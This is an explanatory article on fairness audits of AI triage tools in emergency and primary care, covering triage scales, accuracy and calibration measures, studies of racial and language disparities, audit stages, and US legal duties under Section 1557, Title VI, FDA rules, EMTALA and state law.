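# Fairness audits of AI triage in healthcare

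## What AI triage tools do and what a fairness audit checks

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Nurses do most of this work in emergency departments and on medical telephone lines, and software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) now helps them. Some tools estimate a patient's risk of serious illness, and others recommend how soon a clinician should see the patient. A fairness audit tests whether a tool makes more errors, or more harmful ones, for some groups of patients than for others. The groups are mainly those defined by legally protected characteristics, such as race, sex, age or disability. An audit also checks whether the hospital or clinic using the tool meets the applicable legal and ethical standards.

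Undertriage means rating a patient's condition as less urgent than it is, which can leave a seriously ill person in the waiting room. Overtriage means rating it as more urgent than it is, which takes a bed and staff time from someone sicker. Because nobody can observe urgency directly, an auditor has to choose a stand-in for it, called the reference standard, such as admission to intensive care or the judgement of experienced clinicians.

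### How a patient gets a triage level

According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, conceived it in 1998. The nurse works through up to four questions in a fixed order and stops as soon as an answer determines the level, so the sickest patients need only one or two.

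When a 58-year-old woman walks in with chest pain, the nurse first asks whether she needs an immediate lifesaving intervention. If her systolic blood pressure is 80 and her circulation is visibly failing, she does, and she is level 1. If she is stable, the nurse then asks whether her situation is high-risk, whether she is newly confused, and whether she is in severe pain or distress. Chest pain that raises the suspicion of an acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart muscle) makes her level 2. An electrocardiogram within 10 minutes of arrival can help, since an abnormal trace also means level 2.

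If the nurse suspects another cause, such as a strained muscle, the third question is how many kinds of resource the visit will take. Three blood tests count as one resource, while blood tests plus an X-ray count as two. Tablets and a physical examination do not count. Two or more resources mean level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5. Our patient will probably have blood tests and an X-ray, so she is level 3. Finally, the nurse checks her vital signs. If an adult has a pulse above 100, takes more than 20 breaths a minute or has an oxygen saturation below 92%, the nurse reconsiders the level and may move the patient to a more urgent one.

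Whether this woman is assigned level 2 or level 3 therefore depends on what the nurse suspects soon after she arrives. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that cardiac events can appear as fatigue, nausea or weakness, and asks nurses to pay close attention to female patients. It also cites studies in which nurses assigned the right level 59% of the time and answered the high-risk question correctly only about 43% of the time. Unlike the Australian, Canadian and Manchester scales, ESI does not specify how soon a physician should see patients at each level, so how much a wrong level harms a patient depends a good deal on how crowded the department is that day.

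### Kinds of AI triage tool

Most published evaluations concern risk scores, which are statistical models trained on past hospital records. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), describe one that runs in three US emergency departments. The model uses the patient's age and sex, how they arrived, their vital signs, their main complaint and their active medical problems to calculate the chances of critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. The software recommends level 1 or 2 if the chance of critical care or surgery is high enough, and otherwise uses the chance of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a short explanation, and can assign a different level.

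Tools like this can change a department's triage considerably. Levin and colleagues report that in the 180 days after the tool's introduction, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, while the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. Lower-acuity patients often go to a fast track, and the median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. Levin works for Danaher Diagnostics, which has an interest in the product. The before-and-after comparison also cannot rule out other causes. For a fairness audit, it matters more who moved down and whether any group was overrepresented among patients who were sicker than their new level implied.

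Other risk scores predict a single outcome and do not change the triage level. Becker's Hospital Review, in *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, reported on a model trained on more than a million visits to forecast hospital admission. Researchers compared its predictions with those of more than 500 nurses across seven hospitals. Bed managers are among those who would act on such a forecast, so an error may lengthen a patient's wait for a ward without affecting their triage level.

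Language models take in the triage note, the physician's written history and sometimes the patient's own words. They can return a triage level, a ranking or a written rationale, usually for a clinician to consider. HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024) covered an early test by Christopher Williams and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco. The team assembled 10,000 pairs of visits with different ESI levels and had a model judge from the recorded histories which patient was sicker. It performed about as well as a physician reviewing the same kind of material, but comparing two patients is easier than placing one on a five-point scale. Free text also includes details of a person's background that a risk score never receives, so auditors test language models for bias partly by changing such details and running the case again.

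The remaining tools work before the patient reaches a hospital. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes symptom checkers, which advise the patient directly and often with no clinician involved, from decision support for clinicians and from AI triage proper. AI triage proper uses the patient's answers to questions about symptoms, sometimes with the medical record, to recommend self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment or the emergency department. On a telephone line or in a general practice, staff may review the recommendation before anyone acts on it. Patients in England submitted about 2.7 million online consultations in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025, although many of the systems they used contain no AI.

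### The basic measures of accuracy

Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are truly urgent by the reference standard. These are invented figures.

| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags as urgent | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Tool does not flag | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent patients whom the tool flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the share of urgent patients whom the tool misses and who are therefore undertriaged, here 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-urgent patients whom the tool flags anyway, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Medical papers often give its complement, specificity, which is 90%.

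A tool's overall sensitivity can hide differences between groups. If a tool flags 80 of 100 urgent patients, it might flag 52 of the 60 in one group and 28 of the 40 in another, which is a sensitivity of 87% in the first group and 70% in the second. The central purpose of a fairness audit is to find such differences and work out whether they are real and what causes them.

A risk score gives each patient a probability, so someone has to choose the threshold above which the tool flags a patient. A lower threshold catches more urgent patients but also produces more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary escalation.

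Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual outcome rates. In a well-calibrated tool, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the outcome. Poor calibration in one group can harm patients even if the tool ranks them well. For example, if a tool flags patients with a predicted risk of at least 15% and scores everyone in a group at 12%, it will flag none of them, even if 20% of them will need intensive care. A calibrated score of 20% would put them all above the threshold.

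### How well the tools perform

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, October 2026), a systematic review of 27 studies of digital triage. Only four studies were similar enough to combine, and all four tested models that predict critical care or deterioration in adult emergency patients. The models' pooled AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898). AUC is the probability that a tool gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

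In each of the four studies the model also ranked patients better than conventional triage did, by between 0.065 (0.861 against 0.796) and 0.120 (0.860 against 0.740). But the studies date from 2018 to 2021, before hospitals had language models to try, and their results varied so much that the reviewers expect a model's score in a new setting to fall anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.92. Of the 14 prediction studies whose quality they rated, one had a low risk of bias, seven had an unclear risk and six had a high risk, mostly because of weak analysis, missing calibration figures and too little testing at other hospitals.

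For an audit, the review's most important warning is that two tools with the same AUC can miss very different numbers of patients at a given threshold. AUC measures ranking across all possible thresholds, while a hospital runs the tool at only one or a few. Ashour and colleagues add that calibration can worsen in one subgroup while the overall AUC stays high, as in the 12% example above. To show the trade-off at a working threshold, they modelled 10,000 emergency visits and projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms. These projections rely on assumed rates of illness, and no hospital has observed the results.

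There is little evidence that AI triage improves patient outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a June 2026 review of 14 studies, found no prospective or randomized trial, and suggested that one near-perfect AUC of 0.991 in children might come from overfitting or from the model having access to information it should not have had. There is at least one randomized comparison. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, assigned 18,000 adults to an AI-supported system, ESI or the Manchester scale, and reported odds of death in the department 61% lower with the AI system than with Manchester. That is a large effect for a change in sorting method, and it is hard to believe until another hospital replicates it.

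There is even less evidence from primary care. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for prospective studies with real patients and found four. All four tested rule-based tools without machine learning. Undertriage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, partly because the studies defined it differently. None compared accuracy between groups of patients, though two had collected enough demographic data to do so.

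### Disparities in human triage

Human triage matters to an audit of triage software because developers train many tools on records that triage nurses and physicians created, and evaluators then judge the tools against the same staff's decisions. If those records contain unequal treatment, a tool can reproduce it and still look accurate.

In *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026) examined 78,411 mental and behavioural health visits by children aged 5 to 17 at 15 US emergency departments. They could classify 74,564 of these, using vital signs, pain scores, emergency drugs, resources used and how the visit ended. Nurses had overtriaged 57.1% and undertriaged 8.5%. The overtriage figure probably includes some children who were at the right level, because under the ESI handbook, nurses should put a suicidal or violent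 child at level 2, and the database did not record danger to self or others.

Raw undertriage rates differed little by race: 8.1% for Hispanic children, 8.3% for Black children and 8.5% for white children. After adjustment for age, sex, language, time of arrival, hospital and other factors, the odds of undertriage, relative to appropriate triage, were 1.46 times as high for Hispanic children as for white children and 1.28 times as high for Black children. An auditor who looked only at the raw rates would have missed this gap. The pattern could arise if minority children more often went to hospitals with little undertriage overall but fared worse than white children within each hospital, though Hoffmann and colleagues do not establish that this is the explanation. The language gap appears in both the raw and adjusted figures. Undertriage occurred in 10.4% of visits by Spanish-speaking families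 and 8.3% of visits by English-speaking families, and the adjusted odds were 1.31 times as high for Spanish speakers.

Berkowitz, McCollum and Chamberlain (2025), in *Race, ethnicity, and language association with Undertriage in Pediatric emergency medicine*, studied one paediatric trauma centre over about three years and used a narrower definition. They counted a child as undertriaged if the nurse assigned level 4 or 5 and the child then needed admission, oxygen, or intravenous or nebulized drugs. Families who preferred Spanish had adjusted odds of undertriage 1.6 times those of English speakers, and speakers of other languages 1.5 times. Contrary to most earlier work, white children had 2.1 times the odds of Black children, and Hispanic children 1.7 times. The language gap appears under both definitions and in both sets of hospitals, but the direction of the racial gap differs, so a hospital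 cannot assume that it has the national pattern.

All of these studies are observational, so two patients with the same complaint may differ in ways the record does not capture. For instance, a patient with no regular doctor may come to the emergency department with milder problems, and a less urgent triage level might then be correct. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026), a conference abstract, describes an experiment that avoids this problem. The researchers filmed each of four cases three times, with a white, a Black and a Hispanic actor, and showed every nurse one randomly chosen version of each case. The symptoms were identical across versions, so each case had one correct triage level.

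The 191 participating nurses completed 721 cases. They undertriaged 24% of the Hispanic patients, 22% of the Black patients and 18% of the white patients. Before adjustment, these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). After adjustment, the odds of undertriage for Hispanic patients were 1.68 times those for white patients, with a confidence interval (1.002 to 2.82) that barely rules out equal odds. For Black patients the odds were 1.53 times those for white patients, but the interval (0.91 to 2.56) is compatible with equal odds. This is modest evidence that bias at the triage desk contributes to the gaps in hospital records. Only 24% of the invited nurses responded, and each case used one actor per group, so differences in acting could account for part of the result.

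Adult records also show disparities, including the records researchers use most. MIMIC-IV-ED is a public database of about 425,000 emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2011 to 2019. In *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay*, Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed 389,835 of these visits, excluding 35,252 with missing or incomplete information. They matched patients on complaint, pain, vital signs and manner of arrival. Compared with white patients, Black patients had 24% lower odds of being assigned an urgent level (1 or 2) and Hispanic patients had 21% lower odds. Men had 16% higher odds than women.

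When the same matching also included triage level and the patient's later condition, Black patients had 26% lower odds of admission. If some of that gap reflects unequal treatment, a tool trained to predict admission will treat that part as a difference in need, which is the problem of biased labels. The database also links language and insurance only to visits that ended in admission, so auditors can't use it to check triage by language across all patients, even though the studies of children agree most on language.

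### The stages of an audit and who carries it out

An audit works best as a sequence, because each step fixes something that the next one depends on:

1. The auditor defines the scope: which tool and version, in which department, who acts on the output, and which laws and ethical standards apply.
2. Clinicians and the auditor agree on the reference standard, and check whether it is itself biased against any group.
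3. They write down the groups to compare, the measures to use and the tolerance, meaning the largest gap they will accept. They do this before anyone sees results.
4. The auditor collects local records and works out whether each group contains enough urgent patients to reveal a gap that matters.
5. The auditor calculates error rates and calibration for each group. For a language model, the auditor also runs test cases with one patient detail changed.
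6. The auditor studies the tool in use, since nurses may follow its advice for some patients and override it for others.
7. The hospital and the developer correct what they can, and the hospital keeps measuring.

Alamoudi and colleagues suggest, as an example of a tolerance, a gap in sensitivity of no more than 5% between groups, with a review of the model if the gap is larger. The invented tool above, with sensitivities of 87% and 70%, would far exceed that limit.

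The developer can do parts of a fairness audit well because it has the model, the training data and often records from many hospitals, which help when patient groups are small. But it also has a product to sell, and good results elsewhere do not show how the tool behaves in a department with different patients. The hospital holds the local records and can see what its nurses do with the recommendations, but it may lack statisticians and may not know how the model works. An outside auditor, such as a university team or a specialist firm, is independent but relies on the developer and hospital for access. A regulator can demand evidence and restrict a product, but it more often reviews audits than runs them. The work is usually shared, so the contract between hospital and developer should settle early who supplies the data, who sees the results and who has to act on a gap between patient groups.

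## What US law requires

No federal statute requires US hospitals to audit their triage software for fairness, but several laws impose duties that a hospital would struggle to show it had met without such an audit. The most specific is section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Section 1557 bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In July 2026 HHS changed a related set of civil rights regulations. The change did not amend section 92.210, but it made what counts as racial discrimination under Section 1557 less certain.

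### Who and what section 92.210 covers

The duties fall on "covered entities", which in practice means organisations that receive HHS funding. *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, lists hospitals, health clinics, physicians' practices and community health centres as examples, and counts Medicare and Medicaid payments as federal assistance. Nearly every US emergency department is therefore covered. A company that sells triage software but receives no HHS money is not covered, so the hospital is responsible for a model it may be unable to inspect.

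The eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines a patient care decision support tool as any "automated or non-automated" tool that a covered entity uses to support clinical decision-making. This definition covers risk scores that recommend a triage level, language models that propose one, symptom checkers on hospital websites, and the Emergency Severity Index, even when it is used on paper.

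Some software used near the triage desk may fall outside section 92.210. If bed managers use an admission forecast only to plan beds and staffing, the hospital can argue that the forecast supports no clinical decision. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, points out in *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* that many tools used in health care do not meet the section's definition. These tools involve less paperwork, but the general ban on discrimination in section 92.101 still applies to them, as it does to everything else the hospital does.

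### The three duties

Paragraph (a) of section 92.210 prohibits a hospital from discriminating on any of the six grounds through its use of a decision support tool. This prohibition has applied to every such tool, regardless of its inputs, since July 5, 2024. The paragraph contains no exception for a hospital that made reasonable efforts.

Paragraph (b) creates an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify uses of tools with "input variables or factors that measure" one of the six characteristics. Paragraph (c) requires reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each tool identified. Hospitals had 300 days to comply with both, so these duties have applied since May 1, 2025. A list of tools made at the time of purchase will go out of date, because an update may add an input or a department may start using an old tool for a new purpose.

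A hospital's duties would differ between two hypothetical models. Model A predicts intensive care from vital signs, the main complaint, age and sex. Because age and sex are protected characteristics, the hospital must list the model and work to reduce the risk of discrimination, as well as obey the prohibition in paragraph (a). Model B replaces age and sex with the patient's postcode, type of insurance and number of visits in the past year. These can be close proxies for race or disability, and a model can reproduce a racial gap through them. But they do not directly measure a protected characteristic, so on the rule's plain wording only paragraph (a) applies. The hospital does not have to list Model B, but it still breaks the law if it discriminates through the model.

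This result is awkward because Model B may do more harm. Age is a strong predictor of serious illness, so a developer who removed it to reduce customers' paperwork could make the model worse for older patients. An auditor should use the list of inputs to decide what the hospital must document, but test both models the same way.

Few triage models will fall outside paragraphs (b) and (c). The model that Levin and colleagues describe is covered because it uses age and sex. It also uses the patient's active medical problems. The eCFR definition of disability includes a record of an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, so a problem list that mentions paralysis arguably measures disability. The definition of national origin includes a person's linguistic characteristics, so a field for preferred language may measure national origin directly. This matters because the language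 gap was the most consistent finding in the studies of children's triage. Triage notes often open with the patient's age and sex, so a language model that processes them receives both, even though nobody selected them as variables. A cautious hospital would list such a tool.

### What counts as reasonable efforts

The regulation does not define "reasonable efforts". In the preamble to the rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), HHS described what it would weigh, case by case, when judging a hospital's efforts to identify tools:

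- the hospital's size and resources, since HHS expects more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small practice
- whether the hospital used the tool as its developer intended, or adapted it
- whether the developer had given the hospital information about possible discrimination or about protected inputs
- whether the hospital has a process for evaluating the tools it adopts, such as questioning developers, reading the medical literature or reviewing complaints

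The second of these matters a good deal for triage, because a hospital that changes the probability at which the software recommends level 2 has adapted the tool and can no longer rely as heavily on the developer's test results. The third does little to help a hospital that avoided asking about the tool's inputs. According to the preamble, a hospital that has reason to believe a tool uses protected inputs should consult public sources or ask the developer.

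On mitigation, HHS wrote that race is a highly suspect input, while age more often has a sound clinical purpose. A hospital using Model A could therefore start by writing down why the model uses age and sex, then check whether it misses urgent patients more often in some age groups or in one sex. Paragraph (c) requires the hospital to make an effort to reduce the risk, not to guarantee that no gap remains. But the hospital will struggle to explain which risk it tried to reduce if it has never measured its error rates by group.

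HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces these duties. If a hospital fails to supply timely, complete and accurate information, the office can find it noncompliant after attempting a voluntary resolution, and can begin the process of suspending its federal funds. If the office finds discrimination, it can order remedies for both past and current patients. HHS's *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192* (2026) lists several older documents that the office withdrew or disavowed in January 2026. They concerned religious conscience, foster care and the distribution of COVID vaccines, and none dealt with decision support tools.

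### Language, disability and complaints

Other sections of the same regulation apply to triage software that patients use directly. A hospital must take reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access to its services. If it uses machine translation where accuracy is essential, a qualified human translator must review the result. A translator can review a symptom checker's fixed questions in advance, but this requirement is hard to meet when the software instantly translates whatever a patient types.

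Communication with disabled patients must be as effective as communication with others, and websites and apps must be accessible unless this would impose an undue burden or fundamentally alter the service. An auditor who studies only completed assessments will miss patients who could not finish, such as a blind patient whose screen reader stopped working at the second question.

Hospitals with 15 or more employees must also have a grievance procedure and keep the records for at least three years after resolving each complaint. Auditors can use these records as evidence with little extra work, but patients seldom know that software influenced their triage level, so their complaints will rarely mention it.

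### The court ruling on gender identity

The 2024 regulation defined sex discrimination to include discrimination based on gender identity. On October 22, 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi vacated the parts of the rule that did so. HHS wrote in a June 2026 Federal Register notice that it "cannot and will not" enforce them. The other provisions, including Section 92.210, remain in force.

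The court voided the affected sections only to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity, so the regulation's references to pregnancy, sexual orientation, sex characteristics and sex stereotypes stand. An auditor could easily miss this change because the eCFR still listed "gender identity" in July 2026, nine months after the judgment. A hospital may still test for gaps affecting transgender patients, and state law or its own policy may require it to, but it should not cite this part of the federal regulation as the reason.

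Disability law has also changed. In November 2026, HHS released a final rule on gender dysphoria. The National Women's Law Center, which opposes the rule, says in *NWLC on Trump-Vance Administration's Final HHS Rule Weakening Disability Nondiscrimination Protections* (2026) that it weakens protection for people with that condition.

### The end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, as a triage model would if it subtracted points from every Black patient's score. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without intent to do so. Most gaps an audit of triage software is likely to find are of this second kind.

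Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal funds. For decades, HHS regulations under Title VI prohibited both intentional discrimination and practices that disproportionately harmed one group without adequate justification. In cases of disproportionate harm, a regulator would first show the harm, and the hospital could then offer a legitimate reason for the practice. The regulator then had to identify an equally effective alternative with a smaller disproportionate effect, or show that the stated reason was a pretext, according to *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury.

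Suppose a tool flags 87% of urgent white patients and 70% of urgent Black patients. Under the old test, the hospital might have answered that its threshold kept false alarms from overwhelming the department. The regulator could then have pointed to a retrained version of the model that narrowed the gap between the two groups without producing more false alarms. If the hospital had no good answer, it would have been liable even if it had not intended to discriminate.

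HHS removed disparate impact liability from its Title VI regulations in a final rule announced on July 23, 2026, which took effect immediately. *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), by LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers, lists the main deletions: the ban on "criteria or methods of administration" that have a discriminatory effect, a requirement to take affirmative action to overcome the effects of past discrimination, and a permission to give special consideration to race to reach groups that a programme serves poorly.

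In its announcement, HHS argued that the deleted provisions went beyond the statute, which it reads as prohibiting only intentional discrimination, and that they encouraged hospitals and others to balance their figures by race to avoid enforcement. According to LeadingAge, HHS added that disparate-impact liability raises constitutional concerns and increases compliance costs, and that it would have sought the change even without the president's order. That order, issued in April 2025 and quoted in the Federal Register (2025), made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Justice Department had changed its own Title VI regulations in December 2025.

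The fullest objections were to the Justice Department's rule, but they apply equally to HHS's July rule. Rosenbaum (2026), in *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI of the 1964 Civil Rights Act*, points out that the statute prohibits "discrimination" and does not mention intent. Officials wrote the effects test into the first regulations soon after Congress passed the Act, which she takes as good evidence of what Congress meant. She also fears that the Justice Department's reasoning puts government collection of racial data in doubt. Without such data, auditors could not compare error rates between racial groups. NHeLP argued that without the effects test, discriminatory effects in health care will be harder to identify, prevent and remedy. It also objected that the public had no chance to comment on the Justice Department's rule, and HHS likewise issued its rule without a comment period.

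HHS's worry about racial balancing is reasonable in at least one triage case, since a hospital could close the measured gap by flagging more patients of one race regardless of how sick they are. But the usual remedies for a biased model are better outcome labels, more representative data and corrected inputs, none of which requires staff to treat two equally sick patients differently.

Under the July rule, HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it evaluates whether discrimination was intentional. A racial gap alone will rarely prove intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about sex discrimination, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. A hospital that knows its tool undertriages Black patients and keeps using it because replacement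 is expensive probably does not meet that standard. But an investigator could add the record of what the hospital knew to other evidence, such as unexplained departures from its own procedures. Some hospital lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to measure, but that would leave the hospital in a weak position under section 92.210, which calls for it to look.

### What the change does to Section 1557

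Section 92.101(b) links the two sets of regulations by requiring hospitals to comply with the "specific prohibitions on discrimination" in HHS's regulations under four older statutes: Title VI for race, colour and national origin, Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act for disability, Title IX for sex, and the Age Discrimination Act. It cites the Title VI regulations as part 80 of the Code, without giving a date.

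If that reference means part 80 as it now stands, section 92.101(b) stopped banning racially discriminatory effects when the July rule took effect. This reading is more natural because the text refers to the regulations without reproducing them. The argument against it is that part 80 included an effects test when HHS adopted the 2024 rule, and HHS should not be able to change Section 1557's requirements by editing a different regulation without public comment.

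Little has changed for age and disability, because HHS kept the bans on discriminatory effects in its regulations under the Age Discrimination Act and Section 504, and section 92.101(b) still incorporates both. If a triage tool misses more urgent cases among patients over 80 or among wheelchair users, the hospital may have to justify the effect even if nobody intended it. Age law allows some distinctions that a programme needs for its normal operation, which will often protect the use of age as a clinical predictor. The law on sex discrimination is less clear, because HHS's Title IX regulations have no equally general ban on discriminatory effects.

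Two other provisions leave room for a racial claim based on effects. Under section 92.101(b)(2), the list of specific prohibitions does not limit the general ban in section 92.101(a), so a patient could argue that an unintended racial gap violates the general ban directly. Section 92.3 makes the protection under Title VI and its regulations a minimum for Section 1557, so weakening Title VI protection would not automatically weaken any greater protection under Section 1557. Neither provision settles the matter, because the regulation does not specify whether "discrimination" includes unintended effects.

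Commentators claim more than the legal text does. Rosenbaum, writing before HHS acted, treats disparate impact as a core feature of Section 1557. LeadingAge reads the July rule as limited to Title VI. That is true of the regulations the rule amended, but it leaves open what the cross-reference now incorporates. A hospital could argue, however, that Section 1557 covers only intentional race discrimination, because it prohibits discrimination "on the grounds prohibited under" Title VI and HHS now maintains that Title VI reaches only intentional conduct.

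In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals cannot sue under Title VI's disparate-impact regulations, which left enforcement to federal agencies. LeadingAge concludes that people with such claims now effectively have no recourse under Title VI. A federal case against a hospital over an unintended racial gap in triage therefore looks unlikely under the present administration. But a later administration could restore the effects test, and a hospital may keep a triage tool for many years.

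The same uncertainty affects the duty to mitigate, because paragraph (c) of section 92.210 covers the risk of "discrimination", so its scope depends on what that word means. The duty to identify tools is unaffected, because it depends only on their inputs. A model that uses race as an input needs attention however "discrimination" is read, because it treats patients differently by race. Setting different thresholds for different groups raises the same legal concern, which is best discussed with the methods for correcting a gap.

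### Certified health records software

A hospital cannot list a tool's inputs unless someone discloses them. HHS's health-technology office partly addressed this in a 2024 rule on certifying electronic health record systems. Since January 2025, developers of certified systems that supply a predictive tool have had to give users a set of facts about it, called source attributes. These include the tool's intended use, whether its inputs include race, ethnicity, language, sex or date of birth, how the developer tested it, and any measures of fairness. For a triage model built into the records system, these facts are close to the inventory entry that section 92.210 calls for.

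The rule binds software developers, not hospitals, and offers weaker assurance about tools that a hospital buys from another company or builds itself. In December 2025 the office proposed removing the source-attribute requirements as part of a wider deregulation of certification. An auditor should check whether a final rule has taken effect before relying on those requirements. Either way, a hospital can protect itself by requiring the same disclosures in its contract.

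### When triage software is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse a medical image or a signal, such as an electrocardiogram trace. It must work from medical information about the patient, give recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for each one, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

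The last condition is the hardest for emergency triage software to meet. The explanation that comes with a recommendation may show a nurse that age and a fast pulse raised the score, but not why they raised it so much. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA took the view that software for time-critical decisions falls outside the exemption. In January 2026 it replaced that guidance with a more permissive version, which among other things relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation. A developer's claim that its product is exempt may therefore depend on which version of the guidance it relied on.

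This exemption covers only software for professionals, so symptom checkers that advise patients directly cannot use it. However, the FDA often chooses not to enforce device rules against low-risk products. Lists of FDA-cleared "triage" products can mislead auditors, because many of these products reorder scans in a radiologist's queue and are not used at the triage desk.

FDA clearance does not show that a tool meets section 92.210, because the FDA clears a product for its stated use and section 92.210 covers how a particular hospital uses it. Clearance helps mainly by recording the intended use, so an auditor can check whether the hospital has departed from it.

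### The emergency screening duty

The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) of 1986 applies to hospitals that take part in Medicare and have an emergency department. These hospitals must give anyone who comes to the department and asks for care an appropriate medical screening examination to establish whether the person has an emergency condition. If so, the hospital must stabilise the patient or arrange a proper transfer. The hospital may not delay the examination to ask about insurance.

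Under federal guidance, triage does not count as the screening examination. A department can use software to move a level 5 patient to the back of the queue, but not to send that patient home or to an urgent care clinic before a qualified clinician has done the screening. Using insurance status as an input is also risky, because it could make uninsured patients wait longer, which is close to what Congress wanted to prevent.

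Federal appeals courts have generally judged whether a screening was "appropriate" under EMTALA by asking whether the hospital gave the patient the same screening it gives others with similar symptoms. An audit that finds that Spanish-speaking patients with chest pain wait longer than English speakers with the same complaint has therefore also found a possible EMTALA problem, even though the Act is not a civil rights statute and does not mention race or sex. Patients can sue hospitals directly under the Act.

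### State law

Section 92.3 preserves state laws that add protection against discrimination. Some states still prohibit unintended discriminatory effects. California does so in programmes that receive state funds, and New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 under a civil rights law that covers hospitals. The racial gap in the earlier example could therefore expose a Newark hospital to a claim that HHS would no longer bring.

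State AI laws vary more. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. The Act also requires health care providers to tell patients when AI is used in their care, with some extra time in an emergency. If a California clinic or hospital uses generative AI to send patients clinical information, it must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has reviewed the message. The California law would often apply to a language model that answers triage questions on a hospital's website.

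The original 2024 version of Colorado's AI Act went furthest. It required organisations that use high-risk AI, including in health care, to assess it for discriminatory effects, with an exception for some recommendations that a clinician must act on. The legislature postponed the start to June 30, 2026, and lawmakers have since worked on replacing the act, so a Colorado hospital should check the current statute rather than rely on summaries of the original. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal those laws, and hospitals must follow them unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

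### From duties to evidence

| Duty | Source | Evidence the audit must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Do not discriminate through a decision support tool | Section 92.210(a) | Undertriage and overtriage rates by race, national origin, sex, age and disability, for every tool; the hospital's reasons for choosing the tool and its thresholds |
| Identify tools that measure a protected characteristic | Section 92.210(b) | A dated inventory of tools, versions, uses and inputs; questions to developers and their answers; the date of the next review |
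| Make reasonable efforts to mitigate | Section 92.210(c) | For each listed tool, the clinical reason for each protected input, the risk found, the steps taken and the person responsible |
| Avoid unjustified effects by age or disability | Section 92.101(b) | Error rates for these groups; the justification for any gap; results for less harmful alternatives |
| Do not intentionally discriminate by race, colour or national origin | Title VI after July 2026 | Any gap found, who learned of it and when, and what the hospital did next |
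| Give meaningful access to patients with limited English | Section 92.201 | Results by preferred language; a qualified translator's review of machine-translated material |
| Communicate effectively with disabled patients | Sections 92.202 and 92.204 | Accessibility tests; the share of patients who start but do not finish an assessment |
| Handle grievances | Section 92.8 | Triage complaints from at least the past three years, checked against the tool's output |
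| Disclose source attributes, if the rule still applies | Health IT certification rule | The developer's disclosures, or equivalent information under the contract |
| Meet device requirements | FDA law | The developer's written position on device status; proof that local use matches the intended use |
| Screen everyone who seeks emergency care | EMTALA | Time from arrival to screening by group, for similar complaints; proof that the tool sends nobody away unscreened |
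| Follow state civil rights and AI laws | The state where the hospital operates | A dated legal check; copies of patient notices; any impact assessment the state requires |

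## What EU and UK law requires

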